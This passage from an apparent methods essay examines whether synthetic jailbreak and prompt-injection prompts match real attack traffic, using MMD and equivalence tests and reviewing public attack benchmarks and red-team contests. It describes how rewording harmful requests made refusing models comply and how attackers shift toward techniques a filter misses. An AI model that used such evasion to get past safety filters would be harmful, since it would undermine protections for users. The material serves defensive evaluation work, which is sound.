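The combined kernel can still detect any difference between the distributions of embeddings, but with a small ε it may need a lot of data to detect one that affects only style. The company could also test labels and wording separately, with a stricter threshold for each, and would then know which one caused a rejection. In either case, it has to decide how much style should count. The prompts alone don't determine this, so the company would have to find out which changes of style affect whether an attack succeeds against its chatbot.

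## How far are synthetic prompts from real attacks, as far as anyone can measure?

Even with a well-chosen kernel, an MMD test only compares the generator with the reference sample. Whether the result extends to the company's attack traffic depends on how the company found the 500 attacks in that sample. Researchers without a traffic log use public collections of conversations, forums where people share jailbreaks, or attack competitions. Each of these sources leaves out some attacks, and the omissions are usually not random.

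### What each source leaves out

A provider's logs come closest to attack traffic, but outsiders can't see them because of privacy restrictions, and even the provider's researchers may see only part of them. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, requests sent through other software, and conversations with attached files. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would probably switch off data sharing or use a temporary chat, and a prompt injection may well arrive in a file, so these exclusions probably remove a larger share of attacks than of ordinary conversations.

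Laboratories also select which logged conversations to use in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on "Production Benchmarks", a test set built around real conversations that earlier models had not handled well. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It was less careful in the earlier GPT-5 card, where it described the conversations in these benchmarks as "representative of production data".

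The choice of prompts greatly affects the measured violation rate. On the harassment part of the benchmark, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also had the model write new replies in conversations that broadly represented recent traffic, and estimated that about 0.056% of all its replies might break the same policy. The first figure is about 300 times the second, but both can be right because most users never ask for anything related to harassment.

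For jailbreaks, the same card relies on a test derived from red-teaming exercises. The card describes the scenarios as realistic but doesn't compare them with attacks from the logs. In September 2026, OpenAI again combined the two kinds of source, testing GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from production and from human red-teaming. Such tests can compare how well models resist attacks, but they don't measure the mix of attacks in the logs.

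Outsiders often use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, so anyone planning a fraud had good reason not to take part. *JailbreaksOverTime* searched about 19,700 WildChat prompts and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27%. The researchers had an open language model answer every prompt, then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged. This method would have counted a jailbreak as harmless if it didn't work on that model.

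Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared WildChat with OpenAI's private traffic. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rates in production. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, as for the rest. The study measured mistakes by models, not attacks by users, but many prompt injections target agents, so WildChat is probably a poor guide to prompt injections too.

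Forum posts show which exploits people share, but seldom what they use them for. *JailbreaksOverTime* also drew on JailbreakHub, a collection of posts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Among its 2,674 distinct posts labelled as jailbreaks, the researchers found 866 reusable exploits with no harmful request attached and only 72 that included one. Most of the other posts were role-play stories written for a single purpose. Forum posts also can't show how often people use an exploit, and an attacker with a profitable technique has little reason to post it.

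Competitions produce far more data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging and succeeded with 8,648. The organisers chose the 37 goals, so we can't learn from the attacks what real attackers want. Participants saw the models' responses before deciding what to submit and didn't risk a ban or prosecution. Each person submitted 146 attacks on average, so the effective sample size is far below 67,634.

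Organisers often select attacks again before they release a benchmark. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), researchers filtered the entries of an earlier contest with a strict automated judge and took at most five attacks for each combination of goal and model, which left 4,700. The limit makes the benchmark more varied, but a combination with 500 good attacks contributes no more than one with five, so the proportions in the benchmark don't even represent the contest.

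These human attacks can still be used to judge how effective synthetic attacks are. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares how often OpenAI's automated attacker and human contestants succeed, though this doesn't measure how closely their attacks resemble each other. The paper also notes that humans may find kinds of attack that the model doesn't.

### When a filter collects the reference sample

Suppose the company receives 862 attacks over six months, 60% of them blunt requests and 40% disguised. The staff log only the attacks that an existing filter catches, and it catches nine in ten of the blunt ones but only one in ten of the disguised ones.

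| Kind of attack | Sent to the chatbot | Share caught | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 517 (60%) | 90% | 465 (93%) |
| Disguised | 345 (40%) | 10% | 35 (7%) |

The company now tests two generators with a label kernel that distinguishes only these two kinds of prompt. The first generator writes 93% blunt prompts, the same share as in the log, so its squared MMD from the log is zero and it should pass. The second writes 60% blunt prompts, as real attackers do. Its squared MMD is 2 × 0.33², or about 0.22, so the test would almost certainly reject it.

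Logging more attacks would not help. With 50,000 of them, 93% would still be blunt, and the company would be even more confident in the wrong generator.

The problem gets worse if the company trained the filter on its own synthetic prompts. Such a filter is best at catching attacks that resemble those prompts, so the log will resemble them too. If a test then found no difference, that would be partly because of how the company built its log.

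Other ways of finding attacks introduce other biases. If staff trace harmful replies back to their prompts, they will log only attacks that succeeded. Relying on customers' complaints will miss attacks that harmed nobody or whose victims didn't notice.

In principle, the company could correct the proportions by weighting each logged attack by one over its chance of being caught. In the example, a weight of 1.1 for blunt attacks and 10 for disguised ones would roughly restore the true mix. But the company would have to know how many disguised attacks the filter misses, and it can't learn that from the log. Weighting also can't restore a kind of attack that the filter never catches, because the log contains no examples of it.

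To estimate what the filter misses, someone has to read a random sample of all prompts, including those that looked harmless. Attacks are so rare that, at the rate in the WildChat sample, staff would have to read about 180,000 prompts to find 500. A smaller random sample could still serve as a check. Reading 10,000 prompts would turn up about 27 attacks. In the example, about 11 of them (40%) would be disguised, far more than the 7% in the log.

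### Two benchmarks compared with ordinary chat

Kaur used MMD to compare attack prompts with prompts from real users. The attack prompts were 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests. The user prompts were 9,089 distinct opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. Kaur represented every prompt both with TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones, and with a 384-dimensional sentence embedding.

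On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user messages. Their average similarity to one another was 0.18 with TF-IDF and 0.19 with the embedding, while their average similarity to user messages was 0.057 and 0.055, respectively.

A representative set of real attacks would probably show a similar pattern. Attackers ask about fraud, weapons and hacking far more often than other users do, so their prompts should resemble one another more than they resemble requests for recipes or homework help. The ratio therefore shows that the benchmarks cover a narrow part of what people ask chatbots, not that the prompts are unlike real attacks.

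Kaur also computed the MMD, using a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages the Wasserstein distance over many random one-dimensional projections. The distances ranged from 0.014 to 0.020 between a benchmark and the user messages, and from 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks. Kaur concludes that both benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks.

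The distances are hard to interpret. Kaur gives one range for both measures, with no p-value and no distance between two samples of ordinary messages for comparison. Sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the distances. If the figures include biased estimates of the squared MMD, and random prompts have an average similarity of 0.6, two samples from the same source would be about 0.002 apart at these sample sizes. But in Kaur's figures, AdvBench is about as far from HarmBench as from ordinary chat. Either the two benchmarks contain very different requests, or these distances depend only weakly on whether a prompt is an attack.

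Kaur doesn't claim to have measured the distance to real attacks. An attack benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attack traffic, as its designers intend. To check whether a benchmark is close to real attacks, researchers would need a large public corpus of them, and Kaur could not find one. Kaur considers building such a corpus more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

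### Overt wording and near-copies

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and three-word phrases in the same two benchmarks. Many of them make bad intent obvious, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers hide what they want, so prompts with such language mainly test whether a model reacts to alarming words.

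They also measured repetition, counting a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the benchmark reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicates. At 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

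The repetition means the 520 prompts test far fewer than 520 different requests. But repetition isn't evidence that the prompts are unrealistic, because real attackers also copy one another and resend prompts that worked. GSM8K is a reasonable standard for variety, but mathematics problems can't show how repetitive real attacks are.

The argument about wording has a similar weakness, because Golchin and Wetter base their picture of real attackers on earlier security research and their own judgement, and didn't compare the benchmarks with attack traffic. They write that even attackers with very little skill rarely use such open language. That is plausible for someone planning a fraud, but less so for the curious users in Grosse and Ebert's survey, many of whom may have asked directly for what they wanted. The benchmarks also consist mostly of payloads, which testers often combine with a separate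 exploit, so some of the bluntness is deliberate.

Wording affects test results, though. Models that refused nearly all of the original prompts complied with most of them after Golchin and Wetter reworded them to remove the alarming language. No one has measured how discreet real attackers are, but if they are more discreet, a developer who tests only with blunt prompts could greatly overestimate how safe a model is.

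### Simulated users and real ones

Better measurements exist for synthetic text unrelated to attacks. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models that simulate users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had a model summarise what each user wanted. Each simulator then pursued the same goals in conversation with an AI assistant.

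To compare real and simulated users, Mehri and colleagues had another model describe how each user behaved, such as how they phrased requests, gave feedback and supplied background. They embedded the descriptions, sorted them into 500 clusters and calculated the share of real users and the share of simulated users that fell in each. Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they become more different.

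Mehri and colleagues also included the baseline that Kaur's study lacks, the divergence between real users. They matched each real conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal. The divergence between the two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. For the best simulators, the divergence from real users was 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing, about 9 and 20 times as high. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users.

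The simulators tended to make the same mistakes. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, so many resembled one another far more than they resembled people. A match between the company's prompts and those from a second generator is therefore weak evidence that either set is realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators for coding, wrote messages that were too friendly and grateful, and seldom produced the terse commands that real users type. Mixing its conversations with those of GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence only from 0.246 to 0.226.

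The gap almost disappeared when Mehri and colleagues embedded the conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour. They attribute this to shared words and subjects, as expected given that the simulators had received the real users' goals. For the same reason, a company that gives its generator the payloads from its log could find that an ordinary text embedding shows little difference between synthetic and real prompts, even if no attacker would behave like the generator.

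Some of the measured gap may come from a difference in the assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to a much newer assistant. People probably react differently to better answers, and the baseline doesn't account for this because it compares only real users who had the older models.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* by comparing single questions. They were building a chatbot for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. A Google tool generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

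The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. The students also concentrated on fewer subjects. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of their questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered. Questions about internships were more than four times as common in the generated set as in the real one.

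The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of categories was 0.203 bits. To check whether the unequal sample sizes explained this, Kucia and Gawlik repeatedly drew samples of 165 generated questions, matching the number of student questions with a known source page. On average, these samples diverged from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits.

| Comparison | Synthetic against real | Two samples from the same source |
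|---|---|---|
| Coding conversations, best simulator (Mehri and colleagues) | 0.246 | 0.028 |
| Writing conversations, best simulator (Mehri and colleagues) | 0.411 | 0.020 |
| Categories of student questions (Kucia and Gawlik) | 0.203 | 0.016 |
| Attack benchmarks and ordinary chat (Kaur) | 0.014–0.020 | not reported |

The studies used different measures and representations, so figures can be compared only within a row. In the first three rows, the synthetic text differs from the real text 9 to 20 times as much as two samples from one source differ from each other.

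The difference also affected the chatbot's search results. The correct page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the search method, but for 53% to 55% of the students' questions, a drop of 29 to 37 percentage points. The method that scored highest on the generated questions had no advantage on the students' questions.

The students in this study were answering a survey, not using the chatbot, so even the "authentic" questions are a stand-in for real traffic. Kucia and Gawlik also used the tool's default settings and didn't ask it to imitate students, so a developer who made an effort could probably get closer to the students' questions.

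An attack generator may have similar faults, since developers often use the same language models to write the prompts. The company could check whether its synthetic attacks are longer and more polite than the logged ones, or spread too evenly across subjects. But neither study reports how large these differences are for attacks. Real attackers may be easier to imitate than real customers if many paste templates from the internet, or harder if the successful ones are unusually inventive.

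### How quickly attacks change

A reference sample also goes out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* tracks jailbreaks from February to December 2023, but most of its attack traffic is reconstructed. The researchers collected 76 exploits from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten attacks at random. About half the draws favoured the exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. This produced 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 attacks, and another 900 came from forum posts. Only the 54 jailbreaks from WildChat, about 1.4% of the total, are known to be prompts that someone sent to a chatbot.

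Nearly all the exploits lacked a payload, so the researchers added harmful requests chosen at random from other collections. The benchmark can therefore show how the popularity of exploits changed, but not whether attackers began asking for different things.

The researchers trained a detector on the first month and kept it fixed. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. The exact figures depend on how well votes on a website predict what people use, which nobody has checked. A fixed set of synthetic prompts that matched the attacks of February 2023 would presumably have grown outdated in much the same way.

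Regular updates largely solved the problem in this experiment. When the researchers retrained the detector every week, using its own predictions as labels, it missed only 0.3% of attacks over the whole period. This worked because the exploits changed slowly enough for last week's detector to detect most of this week's attacks. The updated detector did badly on attacks unlike any in its training data, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods absent from the benchmark.

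Ordinary traffic seems to change less abruptly. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using conversations from an earlier model's deployment, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But most people who chat with a model aren't trying to get past its defences.

### Attackers who respond to the filter

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. If attackers know about the company's filter and try to evade it, the filter can change the traffic that the company's synthetic prompts are supposed to match.

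Suppose attackers use two techniques equally often, and the company's generator reproduces this mix exactly. A filter trained on the synthetic prompts blocks 95% of attacks that use the easily recognised technique, but only 5% of those that use the other. Suppose also that attackers shift towards what gets through, so that each technique's future share is proportional to its present share times its success rate. The easily recognised technique then falls from 50% of the traffic to 5%, and the other rises to 95%. With the label kernel, the squared MMD between the synthetic prompts and the attack traffic rises from zero to about 0.41, although the generator hasn't changed.

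The company causes this change itself by using its synthetic prompts successfully, unlike a change in fashion on a forum. The better the filter works against the attacks in the reference sample, the more reason attackers have to send something else. Real attackers would probably react less neatly than in the example. Some give up, others never notice the filter, and competent ones may invent a third technique that neither the log nor the generator contains.

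The company might not notice the change. If it now logs only what the filter catches, the log contains 95% of the attacks that use one technique, which makes up 5% of the traffic, and 5% of the attacks that use the other, which makes up the rest. These are equal numbers of attacks, so the log is still split evenly between the two techniques. In a new test, the synthetic prompts would match the log as well as before, even though nearly all of the real attacks use the technique that the filter rarely catches.

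## Can any test certify that two sets of prompts are close enough?

Suppose the company overcomes the problems with its log and collects a random sample of all attacks on its chatbot. Even then, a p-value above 0.05 from an ordinary MMD test wouldn't certify that the company's synthetic prompts are close to real attacks. The significance level limits only how often the test rejects a perfect generator, so a bad one could still pass often.

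### Small samples pass most easily

The figures below give the approximate chance that a generator passes if it omits a family making up 10% of the attack traffic. They rely on the assumptions of the earlier power calculation, in which the squared MMD between the missing family and the generator's output is 0.5.

| Prompts per side | A perfect generator passes | The generator without the family passes |
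|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 95% | 78% |
| 140 | 95% | 20% |
| 500 | 95% | Almost never |

With 20 prompts per side, the bad generator passes almost as often as the perfect one, so a pass is hardly evidence for either.

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens points out that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can rule out differences large enough to matter.

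### Reversing the hypotheses

For MMD with a margin θ, an equivalence test has the hypotheses

null hypothesis: MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ
alternative: MMD(P, Q) < θ

where P is the distribution of the attack traffic and Q that of the generator's output. The company certifies the generator only if it can reject the null hypothesis. At the 0.05 level, it would certify a generator that lies outside the margin at most 5% of the time. A small sample now makes passing harder, because it provides less evidence against the null hypothesis.

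Encoded prompts made up 10% of the logged attacks and 14% of the synthetic ones. A common procedure, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the true gap isn't too far below zero or too far above it. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. Here the interval runs from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points, so the company could certify that the shares are within seven points of each other, but not within five. The ordinary test had already rejected equality with a p-value of 0.013, which is consistent with this result because the shares can differ and still be within seven points of each other.

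For MMD, one test is enough because a distance can't be negative. But the estimated MMD can't simply replace the true one. *Picture the Epsilon*, a 2026 paper on image privacy, puts a sample MMD into a formula meant for the true value and warns that the result is only a point estimate until someone accounts for the sampling uncertainty.

A test can be called an "equivalence test" even when equivalence is its null hypothesis. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, uses the term for a test whose null hypothesis is that a probability lies within a small tolerance of one half. Rejecting that hypothesis shows a lack of equivalence, and a small sample makes the test easier to pass because it makes rejection less likely.

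### Two equivalence tests for MMD

The company can't get the threshold for an equivalence test by shuffling labels. Zhou, Peng and colleagues explain in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2026) that real and synthetic items aren't interchangeable when their distributions may differ. Shuffling shows how the statistic behaves when the distributions are identical, but the company needs to know how it behaves when they are θ apart. Many pairs of distributions are θ apart, and the threshold has to work for all of them.

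Liu and Gandy propose two solutions in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. The first, E-MMD-Normal, compares the estimated squared MMD with the squared margin. At the 0.05 level, the company certifies the generator if

(estimated MMD² − θ²) / standard error < −1.645

This assumes the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, which holds in large samples if the two distributions differ. If they are identical, the estimate follows a lopsided distribution, a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. When the margin θ is small, even distributions exactly θ apart are nearly identical, so the normal approximation is poor at the distance where the test depends on it. The usual estimate of the standard error can also be too small. Together, these errors can lead the company to certify generators outside the margin more than 5% of the time.

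The second test, E-MMD-Boot, uses the fact that MMD is a distance and so obeys the triangle inequality, by which a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Write P̂ for the sample of real attacks and Q̂ for the sample of synthetic prompts. Then

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q)

The middle term on the right is the estimated MMD. The other two are sampling errors, the distances between each sample and the distribution it came from. If the true MMD is at least θ, rearranging gives

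θ − MMD(P̂, Q̂) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q)

The left side can therefore exceed the 95th percentile of the combined sampling error at most 5% of the time. The company certifies the generator if the margin minus the estimated MMD exceeds this percentile.

The company doesn't know P or Q, so it can't observe the sampling errors, but it can estimate their size with a bootstrap. It draws 500 attacks with replacement from its 500 real ones and measures the MMD between this resample and the original sample. It does the same for the synthetic prompts and adds the two distances. It repeats this many times and takes the 95th percentile of the sums.

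The triangle inequality holds for samples of any size, but the bootstrap is only approximate in small samples. Liu and Gandy prove that, for any fixed pair of distributions, the rate of false certification is at most 5% in the limit of large samples. They don't prove that one sample size is large enough for every pair.

The first experiments compared bell curves with equal spread and different means, repeating each setting 100 times. The experiments on sample size and margin used two similar tests based on the kernel Stein discrepancy, a related distance that needs a formula for one of the distributions. With 200 observations, the normal version certified too many pairs at the edge of the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version stayed within the 5% limit but certified fewer of the pairs that really were within the margin. The two MMD tests differed in the same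 way.

Liu and Gandy then tried the MMD tests on images of handwritten digits. One sample contained only ones, and the other mixed ones and threes, with the share of threes rising from zero to 100%. The threes correspond to the family of attacks that the company's generator never produces. E-MMD-Normal certified too many mixtures outside the margin, which Liu and Gandy attribute to the 784 dimensions of the images. E-MMD-Boot did not have this problem, and it almost always certified the second sample when that sample contained no threes. With 100 repetitions, a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so these experiments could reveal a serious failure but not a slight one.

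### What 500 attacks can certify

A rough calculation shows how small a margin the company could use with E-MMD-Boot. Assume that the kernel scores identical prompts as 1 and that the squared norm of each mean embedding is 0.4, which means that two random prompts from the same source have an average similarity of 0.4. The typical distance between a sample of n prompts and its own distribution is then

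√((1 − 0.4)/n)

or about 0.035 for 500 prompts. With 500 prompts on each side, the two sampling errors add up to 0.069. The estimated MMD also won't be zero, even for a perfect generator, because E-MMD-Boot uses the biased estimator. It will typically be about 0.049. To certify a perfect generator, the company therefore needs a margin above about 0.12.

When the generator misses a family, the MMD equals that family's share of the traffic times its distance from the generator's output. If that distance is 0.71 (the square root of the 0.5 assumed earlier), a family making up about 17% of the traffic could be missing and the MMD would still be within a margin of 0.12.

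| Real attacks | Synthetic prompts | Smallest usable margin | Missing family within that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.12 | 17% of traffic |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.082 | 12% |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.069 | 10% |
| 48,000 | Unlimited | 0.0071 | 1% |
| 140,000 | 140,000 | 0.0071 | 1% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they use typical sampling errors instead of the 95th percentile. Under the noise assumptions of the earlier power calculation, a test with 500 prompts per side would need a margin of about 0.13 to have an 80% chance of certifying a perfect generator. That margin is wide enough to allow a generator to miss an entire family that makes up 19% of real attacks.

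Dependence among the attacks would raise the 12% in the second row. If the 500 attacks came from 20 campaigns and carried only as much information as 147 independent attacks, as in the earlier example, the figure would be about 20%. The company would also have to resample whole campaigns in its bootstrap, because resampling single prompts would understate the sampling error.

Certifying that no family above 1% is missing takes about ten times as many prompts as detecting a missing one with the ordinary test, which needed 14,000 per side. The difference is much smaller for simple averages. By Lakens's calculation, a study with 100 people per group and 80% power can detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and can rule out one of about 0.41 if the true difference is zero. Many of the extra prompts for MMD are probably needed because the triangle inequality assumes the worst case,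 in which both sampling errors hide as much of the true difference as they can. A less cautious test might need far fewer prompts, but E-MMD-Normal shows that relying on an approximation to reduce the number is risky.

### When closeness is the null hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues want to test whether two datasets are close enough for a model trained on one to work on the other. They find that MMD alone does not reliably show how easily a test can tell two distributions apart. In one simulation, they kept the squared MMD at 0.005 and the sample size at 50, and varied how concentrated each distribution was. An ordinary test gave lower p-values when the distributions were more concentrated, because the estimated MMD varied less.

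They therefore propose the norm-adaptive MMD, or NAMMD. For a Gaussian kernel, or another in the same class with a maximum score of 1, it is

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − ‖P‖² − ‖Q‖²)

where ‖P‖² is the squared norm of P's mean embedding, or the average similarity between two random items from P. If the squared MMD is 0.005 and both average similarities are 0.4, the NAMMD is 0.0016. If both are 0.9, it is 0.0023. The denominator always lies between 2 and 4, so the adjustment can change the relative size of two distances by at most a factor of two.

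NAMMD had modestly higher power than MMD. Across five datasets, its average power was 97.6%, compared with 97.3% for MMD, at a tolerance of 0.1, and 95.5%, compared with 92.8%, at a tolerance of 0.3.

The null hypothesis of this test is that the NAMMD is no larger than the tolerance, so rejecting it shows that the two sets are too far apart. For the company, this would be a better alarm than the ordinary test, because its tolerance could allow for a generator that is slightly too polite, however many prompts the company collected.

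Zhou and colleagues suggest reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance". This isn't a safe way to certify closeness, because a company with 20 attacks could rarely reject anything. Even with 500 prompts per side, their sample-size theorem guarantees an 80% chance of rejection only if the true NAMMD exceeds the tolerance by about 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the worst case, and in the experiments the test usually detected an excess of just 0.01. But the 5% error rate still covers only false alarms, where the test rejects sets that are within tolerance.

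The company could reverse the hypotheses and certify a generator whose estimated NAMMD is far enough below the tolerance. But the threshold would again come from a normal approximation, and with a small tolerance the test would probably fail as E-MMD-Normal does.

### Letting the sample size set the margin

Drug regulators use a fixed range to judge whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, the generic counts as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The range doesn't depend on the size of the trial. No such convention exists for attack prompts, so the company has to justify its own margin.

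One option is to derive it from the available data. Liu and Gandy set the margin to the smallest value at which the test has a chosen power:

θ = θ′ + 95th percentile + 80th percentile

Both are percentiles of the combined sampling error, and θ′ is the largest true distance at which the company wants at least an 80% chance of certification. θ′ was zero in the MMD experiments, so the rule guaranteed an 80% chance only for a perfect generator. With that setting, E-MMD-Boot certified identical distributions nearly every time, because the rule for MMD is overcautious.

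Lakens defends a similar approach for psychology, where researchers can rarely use theory to decide which effects are too small to matter. If they have no better basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that they have enough power to detect. A variant bases the margin on another study's sample size. In one of Lakens's examples, researchers repeated a study of whether seeing organic food makes people's moral judgements harsher. They set the margin at the effect that the original study, with 21 people per group, had a 33% chance of detecting, and they ruled out effects of that size.

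For the company, Liu and Gandy's rule with θ′ at zero would give a margin of about 0.15 with 500 prompts per side. The generator could then miss a family of attacks making up as much as 22% of the traffic and still count as close enough. With 50 prompts per side, the margin would be about 0.48, and the missing family could make up as much as 68% of the traffic. With 20 per side, the margin would be about 0.77, which is more than the assumed distance between the missing family and everything the generator writes, so the generator would count as close enough even if it produced none of the attacks that the chatbot received.

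More data would cause the opposite problem. The percentiles and the margin both shrink towards zero as the samples grow, so any imperfect generator would eventually fail, as it would in an ordinary test. Setting θ′ above zero prevents this, but then someone has to justify the value chosen.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) rules out this approach for drug trials that aim to show a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one. The size of an important difference doesn't depend on the size of the study, so "a small study is not a justification for a wider non-inferiority margin." The guideline also rejects margins based on the difference divided by its standard deviation, because that ratio indicates how hard a difference is to detect but not whether it matters. The same objection applies to using NAMMD to measure how much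 difference the company can tolerate, since NAMMD's adjustment is meant to reflect detectability.

A calculation based on sample size is still useful if the company presents it as a statement about precision. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin that the data support instead of a pass or fail. In the example of encoded prompts, the company would report that the gap is below about 6.3 percentage points. For MMD, the corresponding figure is the estimate plus the 95th percentile of the combined sampling error. With 500 real attacks and 5,000 synthetic prompts, that figure would be at least about 0.08, even for a perfect generator. Readers could then decide whether a distance of 0.08 is acceptable.

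### Comparing two periods of real traffic

The company could also ask whether its synthetic prompts are as close to current attacks as last quarter's attacks were. Zhou and colleagues recommend using a reference pair like this, made up of two datasets whose difference people already accept. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses the same idea to test whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It sets the margin by multiplying the variation in agreement among the human annotators by a factor, such as 0.5 or 0.8, that controls how strict the test is.

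This gives the margin a meaning that managers can understand, but the company has to estimate it from the same short log. If it splits its 500 attacks into two periods of 250, the biased estimate of the MMD between them will be about 0.07 even if the traffic hasn't changed. Using that figure would count sampling noise as part of the tolerance. The unbiased estimate avoids this inflation on average but is still noisy. Zhou and colleagues assume there is enough reference data to treat the tolerance as known.

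If the company had enough data, the margin would depend on how quickly attackers had changed their methods. In a stable period, the margin would be close to zero and no generator could pass. If a family that made up 20% of the attacks disappeared between the two periods, the margin would be about 0.14, and a generator that omitted a different family of the same size could count as close enough.

A change that has already happened may still be harmful. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the fixed detector missed far more attacks after nine months. If the company wouldn't accept that decline, the distance between two periods that far apart is too large to be its margin. Shorter intervals would usually give a stricter margin, but the company would then have to justify its choice of interval too.

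### Starting from the error that matters

The managers care about the attack success rate, so they could start with the error they can tolerate in it. Suppose they accept two percentage points. In the worst case, every attack in a missing family succeeds and no other attack does, so leaving the family out lowers the measured rate by the family's share of the traffic. That share could then be at most 2%. Multiplying it by a distance of 0.71 gives a margin of about 0.014. For that margin, the company would need about 35,000 prompts on each side, or 12,000 real attacks and unlimited synthetic ones.

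The calculation covers only a missing family at that distance. Another difference with the same MMD could affect the success rate more, and a general limit on that effect would require assumptions about how an attack's success relates to the kernel. Liu and Gandy also leave open how to relate an MMD margin to practical criteria of this kind.

The company can at least replace the assumed distance with a measured one. Zhou and colleagues suggest making small, controlled changes to a dataset and finding the largest that is still negligible for the application. The company could delete more and more of one attack family from a copy of its synthetic prompts, see how much the measured success rate changes, and record the MMD at which the error becomes unacceptable. It should repeat this for several families and use the smallest MMD, because deleting a family whose wording resembles other attacks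 produces a smaller MMD for the same share of traffic.

With 500 attacks, the company can't reach a margin near 0.014. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), written to replace the 2005 text, addresses the same situation in medicine. It states that if no feasible trial can rule out an important difference, the sponsor shouldn't choose "an arbitrary achievable margin" but should admit that it can't demonstrate equivalence to the expected standard.

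### An insensitive kernel can produce a certificate

The draft also warns that a trial may lack assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if one exists. A badly run trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. In an ordinary test this only makes it harder to find a difference, but in an equivalence test it makes a false certificate of equivalence more likely.

The choice of kernel has the same effect on MMD. Suppose the company makes the bandwidth so large that every pair of prompts has a similarity of at least 0.995. The squared MMD between any two sets can then be at most 0.01, and the MMD at most 0.1. The sampling errors also shrink, so with 500 prompts per side, any generator would pass with a margin of 0.12. The result would be correct but would reveal nothing about the prompts. A margin is therefore meaningful only for a specific embedding, kernel and bandwidth.

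In medicine, the most direct check on assay sensitivity is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the trial can't distinguish the established drug from the placebo, its finding that two drugs are equivalent is weak evidence. The company could run the same check with a deliberately bad generator, for example by removing a larger family of attacks from its synthetic prompts than the managers would tolerate missing. If the test certifies that generator too, the company shouldn't trust the certificate for the original one.

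## Do results on similar prompts hold for real attacks?

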